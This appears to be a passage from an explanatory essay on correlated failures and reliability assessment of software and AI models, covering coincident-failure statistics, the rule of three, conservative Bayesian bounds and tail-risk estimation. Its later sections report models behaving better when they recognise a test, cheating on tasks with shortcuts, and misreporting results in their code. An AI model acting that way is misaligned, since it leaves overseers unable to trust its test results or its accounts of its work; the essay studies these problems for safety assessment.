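Two programs fail independently only if every input that comes up is equally difficult. Suppose 98% of inputs cause no trouble and the other 2% make half of all programs fail. The overall failure rate is 1%, so independence would give a 0.01% chance that both programs fail, but the true chance is 0.5%, even though neither program was copied from the other. The variance of d, the share of programs that fail on a given input, is also the ρp(1 − p) in the formula that Gorbett and colleagues use for pairs of AI models.

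In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, Littlewood and Miller noticed that programs and inputs can swap roles in this argument. If we pick one program at random and give it two random inputs, the chance that it fails on both is p² plus the variance of failure rates across programs, where p is the average failure rate. The same formula applies to SketchyBot, whose monthly failure rate is unknown. With the Beta(1, 19) distribution, the chance that two given months both fail is about 0.48%, of which 0.25% comes from p² and 0.23% from the variance.

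Littlewood and Miller also showed that using different development methods can help. If the same inputs are not equally difficult for two methods, the covariance between the two difficulties replaces the variance in the formula for the probability of joint failure. The covariance can be negative if one method does well where the other does badly, and joint failures are then rarer than they would be under independence.

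### The same experiment with AI programmers

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's specification to AI coding agents. They combined 23 models, running in five agent systems, with three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced programs that passed the 200 tests. When these programs were run on a million inputs, two or more failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent.

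Changing the language or the agent often made no difference. In 81 of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both failed at least once, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Most of the faulty programs contained the same geometrical mistake. The specification requires a program to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but these programs checked the size of the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

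The test decisively rejects independence for these 48 programs, but it is much weaker evidence about AI programmers in general, because the million inputs all came from a single task and repeatedly revealed the same few mistakes. The models may also have learned similar solutions from the same training data. Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a vote of three, though a vote of three would have averaged less than one failure if the programs had failed independently.

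Difficulty explains why two models are wrong on the same question, but not why they choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) tested this on a public set of multiple-choice results, where random choices among the wrong options would agree 12.7% of the time. Every pair of models agreed more often than that when both were wrong, and more accurate models agreed more. But some questions may have one wrong option that any model is likely to choose. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* allows for this when comparing two models. It takes five answers from each model and measures how often the other models' wrong answers to the same question agree. Agreement above that level suggests the two models share something beyond the question.

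### Did one failure cause the next?

In the log with 20 neighbouring pairs, the first failure in each pair may have caused the second (carry-over), for example by leaving an error in the conversation. Or both queries may have been hard ones about the same subject. An operator needs to know which explanation is right, because clearing the conversation would help only with carry-over.

The outcomes alone may not be enough to settle this. For example, suppose *Pólya's urn* starts with one red ball and nineteen white ones. Each month a ball is drawn, with red meaning failure, and returned with another of the same colour. The urn has pure carry-over, because every failure raises the later risk and every safe month lowers it. After a failure in the first month, the risk in the second is 2/21, or 9.5%.

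If a system has a fixed but unknown monthly failure rate with the Beta(1, 19) distribution, a failure in the first month also makes its risk in the second 2/21. Every possible sequence of failures and safe months has the same probability in this system as in the urn. The first failure causes the higher risk in the urn, while in the fixed-rate system it is only evidence that the rate is high. But we cannot distinguish the two from records of outcomes, even with records from thousands of such systems.

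We can distinguish the urn from the fixed-rate system by resetting each one after a failure. Restoring the urn to one red ball and nineteen white ones returns the risk to 5%, but restoring the fixed-rate system to its original state leaves the risk at 9.5%.

To separate carry-over from the effect of similar queries, an experimenter can shuffle the order of an AI system's queries and reset the system between them.

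| | State kept between queries | State reset after each query |
|---|---|---|
| Original order | Clusters from similar queries or carry-over | Clusters from similar queries only |
| Shuffled order | Clusters from carry-over only | No clusters expected |

If clusters remain in the bottom-right cell, something else caused them, perhaps a search tool that stopped working for an hour. Shuffling makes sense only for queries that don't refer to earlier ones.

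A more direct experiment is to rerun the queries that came after failures, once with the failed history and once with a clean one, in copies of the same system. Suppose the failure rate is 20% with the failed history and 12% with the clean one, compared with 1% for queries in general. Of the 19-percentage-point increase over the general rate, 8 points come from carry-over and 11 from harder queries. The clean history should be as long as the failed one, with correct answers in place of the wrong ones, because length can also cause errors. Cuadron and Gupta ran this kind of experiment when they compared the same coding requests on clean and broken code.

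The experimenter needs about 330 queries for each history to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 20% and 12%. Using the same queries for both histories should reduce that number, because differences in query difficulty then cancel out. Running one query a hundred times cannot replace running a hundred different queries, because all the runs share that query's difficulty.

### How many failures are enough?

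The precision of these tests depends mainly on the number of failures. In Klotz's model, the standard error of λ is about √(λ(1 − λ)/s), where s is the number of failures. With 100 failures and λ at 20%, the 95% interval runs from about 12% to 28%. With ten failures, it runs from zero to about 45%. Crow and Miles found in simulations that the usual estimates of λ are too low on average, so a short record tends to make failures look less clustered than they are.

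The next table gives the chance that counting neighbouring failures would detect dependence at the 5% threshold, for a system that fails on 1% of queries overall.

| True failure rate after a failure | 10 failures in 1,000 queries | 100 failures in 10,000 | 900 failures in 90,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 14% | 79% |
| 5% | 9% | 74% | Over 99% |
| 20% | 62% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

With ten failures, the test would miss even a twentyfold increase in risk more than a third of the time, so failing to reject independence doesn't establish it. It is more useful to estimate the range of dependence consistent with the data and calculate the long-run risk at both ends. In the worked example, if p is 1%, the risk over the next 100 queries falls from 59% when λ is 12% to 52% when λ is 28%. The dependence in the top row of the table, a 2% failure rate after a failure, changes the risk over 100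 queries by less than half a percentage point.

Salako and Zhao have the assessor state a probability that the trials are dependent, instead of accepting or rejecting independence outright. They then calculate the least confidence in the system that the evidence supports. In their example of self-driving cars, more testing is needed after consecutive failures than after the same number of isolated ones.

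More queries will not help detect a cause of failure that every trial in the log shares. If all 90,000 queries went to one model version, they all share whatever training flaw that version may have, so the log provides only one observation of such flaws. The test for excess variance then needs failures from several versions, and a company that has released four versions has only four data points for it.

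## What can a record without failures show?

The tests in the previous section all need failures. A log without any has no neighbouring failures to count and no differences in failure rate between users to measure, and shuffling it leaves it unchanged. Suppose a system has answered 10,000 queries correctly. It might fail independently on one query in a million. Or it might have a 1% failure rate, with a single cause deciding whether all 10,000 queries succeed or fail together. Either way, it had a 99% chance of producing this log. The second failure rate is 10,000 times the first, but we can't use the log to choose between them. Our conclusion about the rate therefore depends on what we know about dependence from other sources.

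### The rule of three

If the trials are independent, a clean record does put a limit on the failure rate p:

1. The chance that all n trials pass is (1 − p)ⁿ.
2. We look for the rate at which this chance drops to 5%, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.
3. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about **3/n**.

If n independent queries produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 30,000 queries without a failure, the bound is 1 in 10,000. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

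"95% confidence" has a narrow meaning here. As Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, it means that a system worse than the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of passing every test. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound, which also depends on what the assessor believed before testing. (For someone who began by treating every rate as equally probable, the two come out almost the same.)

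If the failure rate is at the bound of 1 in 10,000, the next 30,000 queries have a 95% chance of containing at least one failure. Someone who considered every rate equally probable before seeing the record would put that chance at about 50%. So even if failures are fully independent, a clean record is weak evidence that an equally long future period will be clean, and weaker evidence for a longer one.

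Suppose that the 30,000 queries came in 300 sessions of 100, and that the queries in a session either all succeed or all fail, perhaps because they depend on whether the system loaded the right documents at the start. The log then contains only 300 independent trials, and the bound is 3/300, or 1 in 100, which is a hundred times higher than the bound for 30,000 independent queries.

Most real sessions fall somewhere between these cases. If the sessions are independent of each other, we can say that fewer than 1 in 100 contain a failure, even if the queries within a session are dependent. To get a bound per query, we also need to know how many queries fail in a session that contains a failure. If one in a hundred fails, the bound is 1 in 10,000 again, and if ten fail, it is 1 in 1,000. We can't learn this number from a log without failures, so it is safer to state the risk per session and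 compound that.

### The least favourable prior

An assessor needs a prior distribution over the failure rate to turn a record without failures into a probability. Few assessors can justify a whole distribution, but they may be able to justify a single statement about it, for example that they are 75% confident, given how the developers built the system, that it fails on at most one demand in 100,000. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, which Salako and Zhao trace to a 2011 paper by Bishop and colleagues, the assessor considers every prior that agrees with the statements they can justify and reports the lowest confidence that any of those priors would give after the tests.

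In Salako and Zhao's baseline example, this assessor wants to know whether the failure rate is below b, which is 1 in 10,000. Write ε for the rate of 1 in 100,000 and θ for the assessor's prior confidence of 75% (θ is no longer a failure rate here). If the tests are certainly independent, the least favourable prior puts the whole 75% at exactly ε, because any better system would be more likely to pass. It puts the other 25% just above b, because such a system is the most likely of all the unacceptable ones to pass. By Bayes' rule, the confidence after n clean tests is then

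**θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]**.

This rises towards certainty as n grows. But suppose the assessor also gives a small probability φ to positive dependence, meaning that failures tend to follow failures. Salako and Zhao represent this with Klotz's two-state model. In the worst case, all of φ belongs to a system that has a failure rate just above b and always repeats its first outcome, so that it either passes every test or fails every test. It passes any number of tests with probability 1 − b. The confidence becomes

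**θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ − φ)(1 − b)ⁿ + φ(1 − b)]**.

The last term doesn't shrink as n grows, while everything else does. The table shows what happens when φ is 1%.

| Clean tests | Confidence if independence is certain | Confidence with a 1% chance of positive dependence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 87% |
| 50,000 | 99.6% | 97.5% |
| 200,000 | Over 99.9% | 91% |
| 500,000 | Over 99.9% | 34% |
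| 1,000,000 | Over 99.9% | 0.3% |

With the 1% doubt, confidence peaks at about 55,000 tests and then falls, even though every test passes. This is because a long enough record without failures favors the bad system, which repeats its first outcome and has a 99.99% chance of passing a million tests. The good system, which fails independently once in 100,000 tests on average, has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of passing that many.

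This is a lower bound on the assessor's confidence, and a reasonable person could be more confident. Someone with grounds to think that the failure rate might be one in a billion would not become less confident after a million tests without a failure. The method leaves that possibility out because the assessor in the example has not justified it.

The fall matters in practice because, as Salako and Zhao point out, a system can repeat its first outcome for ordinary reasons. The tests may all be easy, the program that generates them may never produce an input in the failure region, or the checker that marks the answers may be unable to recognise a certain kind of failure. In each case a poor system would keep passing no matter how long it was tested.

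Even a slight doubt about independence can matter. In another of their examples, 100,000 clean tests support 99% confidence in a failure rate below 4.7 in 100,000 if independence is certain. With a 0.35% probability of positive dependence, the 99% bound rises to 1 in 10, about 2,000 times as high. The possibility of negative dependence, where failures and successes tend to alternate, has almost no effect, because such a system would be unlikely to produce a long clean run.

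### Systems that may have no faults at all

Some safety systems, such as the ones that shut down nuclear reactors, are simple enough that they may contain no faults. An assessor can then set ε to zero. A fault-free system passes every test, so its term in the formula no longer shrinks, and confidence never falls. As n grows, only the fault-free system and the one that repeats its first outcome remain as explanations, and confidence approaches

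**θ/(θ + (1 − b)φ)**.

With 70% prior confidence in no faults, 10% in positive dependence and b at 1 in 10,000, this is 0.7/(0.7 + 0.9999 × 0.1), or about 87.5%. No number of clean tests can raise the assessor's confidence above that. Reaching 99% would require getting φ below about 0.7%, which takes a different kind of evidence, such as an audit of how the developers generated the tests. If φ is 30%, so that every faulty system might be one that repeats its first outcome, testing leaves confidence at 70%.

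An assessor would probably struggle to justify a fault-free prior for a large AI model. Salako and Zhao don't expect self-driving cars, which rely on machine learning, to be fault-free. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) cites theoretical results suggesting that alignment training may leave small failure probabilities that never reach zero. If so, the rising and falling column of the table is the relevant one for AI.

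### How a few failures can help

A few isolated failures can remove the limit on confidence. A system that always repeats its first outcome passes every test or fails every test, so two failures among a million successes rule it out. Weaker dependence remains possible, but it becomes steadily less plausible as successes accumulate after the failures.

Salako and Zhao illustrate this with a self-driving car that must cause fewer than one fatal accident per 100 million miles, roughly the rate for human drivers in America. If the fleet has no fatal accidents, doubts about independence eventually lower the assessor's confidence. If it has a few isolated ones, confidence can eventually approach certainty, but the fleet has to drive much further and the assessor must start with enough confidence. If the assessor considers positive dependence at least as probable as the car meeting its design goal,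 a few isolated accidents leave their guaranteed confidence permanently at zero.

Testers can estimate the share of failures a checker catches, without waiting for real ones, by adding known wrong answers to the log and counting how many it flags. If that share is c, the rule of three's upper bound on the failure rate becomes 3/(cn). For 30,000 queries with no real failures flagged and a checker that catches half, the bound is 1 in 5,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. This works only if the planted errors resemble the real ones, because a checker that catches every planted arithmetic error can still miss persuasive false answers.

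### Tests that a model can recognise

AI developers test models on benchmarks, which are rarely a fair sample of real use. If the tests leave out a kind of query that makes up 5% of real use, a model could pass any number of them and still fail on about 5% of real queries. With ordinary software, testers can fix this by drawing their tests from the operational profile. But a capable model may notice that it is being tested (*evaluation awareness*) and behave differently.

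Consider the worst kind of model, which misbehaves at some rate u in real use but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share r of tests, its failure rate under test is (1 − r)u. After n clean tests, the rule of three gives a bound on u of

**3/(n(1 − r))**.

With 30,000 clean tests, the bound is 1 in 1,000 if the model recognises 90% of them as tests, and 1 in 100 if it recognises 99%. At 99.99% there is no bound, because the model mistook only about three tests for real use. Even these bounds assume that the model's mistakes are independent. If the tests share a telltale feature, such as a made-up company name, a model that spots it once will probably spot it every time.

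Measuring r is difficult. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) uses a set of test and real-use transcripts to measure how well leading models can tell the two apart, and reports that the models often can. It also reports problems with earlier measurements. Changing the model that produced the real-use transcripts could change the ranking of the models being tested, and a prompt that drew out one model's judgement well could do little better than chance on another.

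A model's internal activity may also differ between tests and real use even when its output doesn't mention the difference. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could tell test prompts from real-use prompts by reading the internal activity of each of six models. Given one prompt of each kind, it would rank them correctly more than 70% of the time at the best layer, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper also describes an outside evaluator who refused to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model so often said it was being tested.

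Noticing a test matters only if it changes what the model does. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured how often two Claude models cheated on a task that offered a tempting shortcut. Adding one line to the prompt, saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the results very tentative because they come from a couple of days' work, and few real tests include such a plain statement that they are tests. But if a model did misbehave five times as often in real use as under test, we would have to multiply any bound on its failure probability that came from tests without failures by five.

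The same experiments show how easily a record can look cleaner than it is. In most environments of peralice's wider benchmark, Fable 5.2 almost never cheated. When the automatic graders did report cheating, peralice first mistook the reports for grader bugs, because the model's account of its work sounded honest. In fact, the model had misreported the numbers in its code. An assessor who trusted its account would have recorded real failures as clean trials.

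Developers' own figures don't show how much evaluation awareness changes a model's behaviour. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 found signs in 43% of transcripts that the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how, or how much, the model's behaviour changed. Without that information, readers can't correct the audit's results for the effect. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, also warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which aspect of awareness was measured.

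### Estimating rare failures from a model's internals

If clean tests reveal so little, one alternative is to look inside the model. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes to estimate the probability of a catastrophic output without ever finding an input that produces one. Developers would first build a *catastrophe detector*, a program that labels each output as catastrophic or not. They would then treat the model and the detector as one large network and work out how often it should output "catastrophic" over a chosen distribution of inputs. One version of the calculation goes layer by layer:

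1. Describe the distribution of inputs in a simple form, such as a bell curve in many dimensions.
2. Calculate approximately how the first layer of the network changes that distribution.
3. Repeat this for each later layer, using the approximation from the layer before.
4. Read off the probability that the last layer gives to a catastrophe.

The proposal applies directly to models that behave well when they suspect a test. Even a very good deceiver should occasionally misjudge the situation, perhaps once in a trillion inputs. No feasible number of tests would catch such a rare error, but an estimate sensitive to probabilities that small could distinguish the deceiver from a harmless model.

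*Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a catastrophe requires three conditions inside the network, each with a one-in-a-million chance. If we understand the network well enough to know that the conditions are independent, we can multiply their probabilities to get 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring the three separately takes about three million samples, while observing the catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸. But if the conditions share a cause and always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher.

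The Alignment Research Center gives a simple case where its own layer-by-layer method makes this kind of mistake. One layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and the next computes the same function again and checks whether the two answers agree. They always agree, but a method that no longer tracks how the first answer was computed treats them as independent coin flips and estimates the chance of agreement at one half.

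The first experiments used small language models and a harmless stand-in for catastrophe, in which the model's top choice for the next word was one particular rare word. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared methods that search for inputs producing the word with methods that extrapolate from the model's internal activity. Both did better than random sampling, but searching for inputs did best, a disappointing result for anyone hoping to avoid that search.

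Another independence assumption caused part of the trouble. One of the internal methods splits each observed pattern of activity into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, so that a thousand observations yield a million artificial ones. This is valid only if the parts are independent, but Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that the method guarantees only that they are uncorrelated. As a result, it tends to overestimate the rarest events. Their replacement sets a series of rising thresholds and multiplies the chances of passing each one *given* that the activity has passed the one before. The simple formula for repeated risks starts from the same chain rule but then assumes independence, which their replacement does not.

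Parulekar and Liu tested this on models with one, two and four layers, for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. When overestimates and underestimates counted equally, the new method did better than the old one on two of the three models and about as well on the third. If underestimates are much worse than overestimates, the old method can still be preferable because it tends to overestimate.

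Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) at the Alignment Research Center studied simpler networks that they could analyse mathematically, with random numbers as connection strengths. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, they estimated probabilities near 1 in 570,000 with a typical error of under 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take. By the rule of three, 5,695 samples without a failure would show only that the probability was below about 1 in 1,900.

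These networks are untrained, however, and a model would acquire a dangerous behaviour through training. Wu and colleagues call trained networks a key challenge and expect that a method for them would need the training history. Michael Winer's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Alignment Research Center, June 2026) describes a plan to watch a model during training, record each new structure as it forms and use these records in the estimate. Winer admits that the group doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial example of this step. It has also spent little time on realistic inputs, or on defining the behaviour it would train a model towards.

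Even a perfect method would depend on the distribution of inputs. If a model can identify a particular future situation in which it could do harm, but the testers can't imagine it, their estimate will leave it out, just as their tests would. The estimate will also leave out any catastrophe that the detector has no chance of recognising.

In *Returning to ARC*, the organisation's executive director, who returned to the post in 2026, estimates that the organisation has about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems surpass people at the work. The plan depends on two assumptions. The director thinks the first, that everything a neural network does has a good explanation, is very likely true. The director gives less than even odds to the second, that finding such explanations is not much harder than training the network. If the plan is going to fail, the director sees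 a significant chance that this will become clear within six to twelve months.
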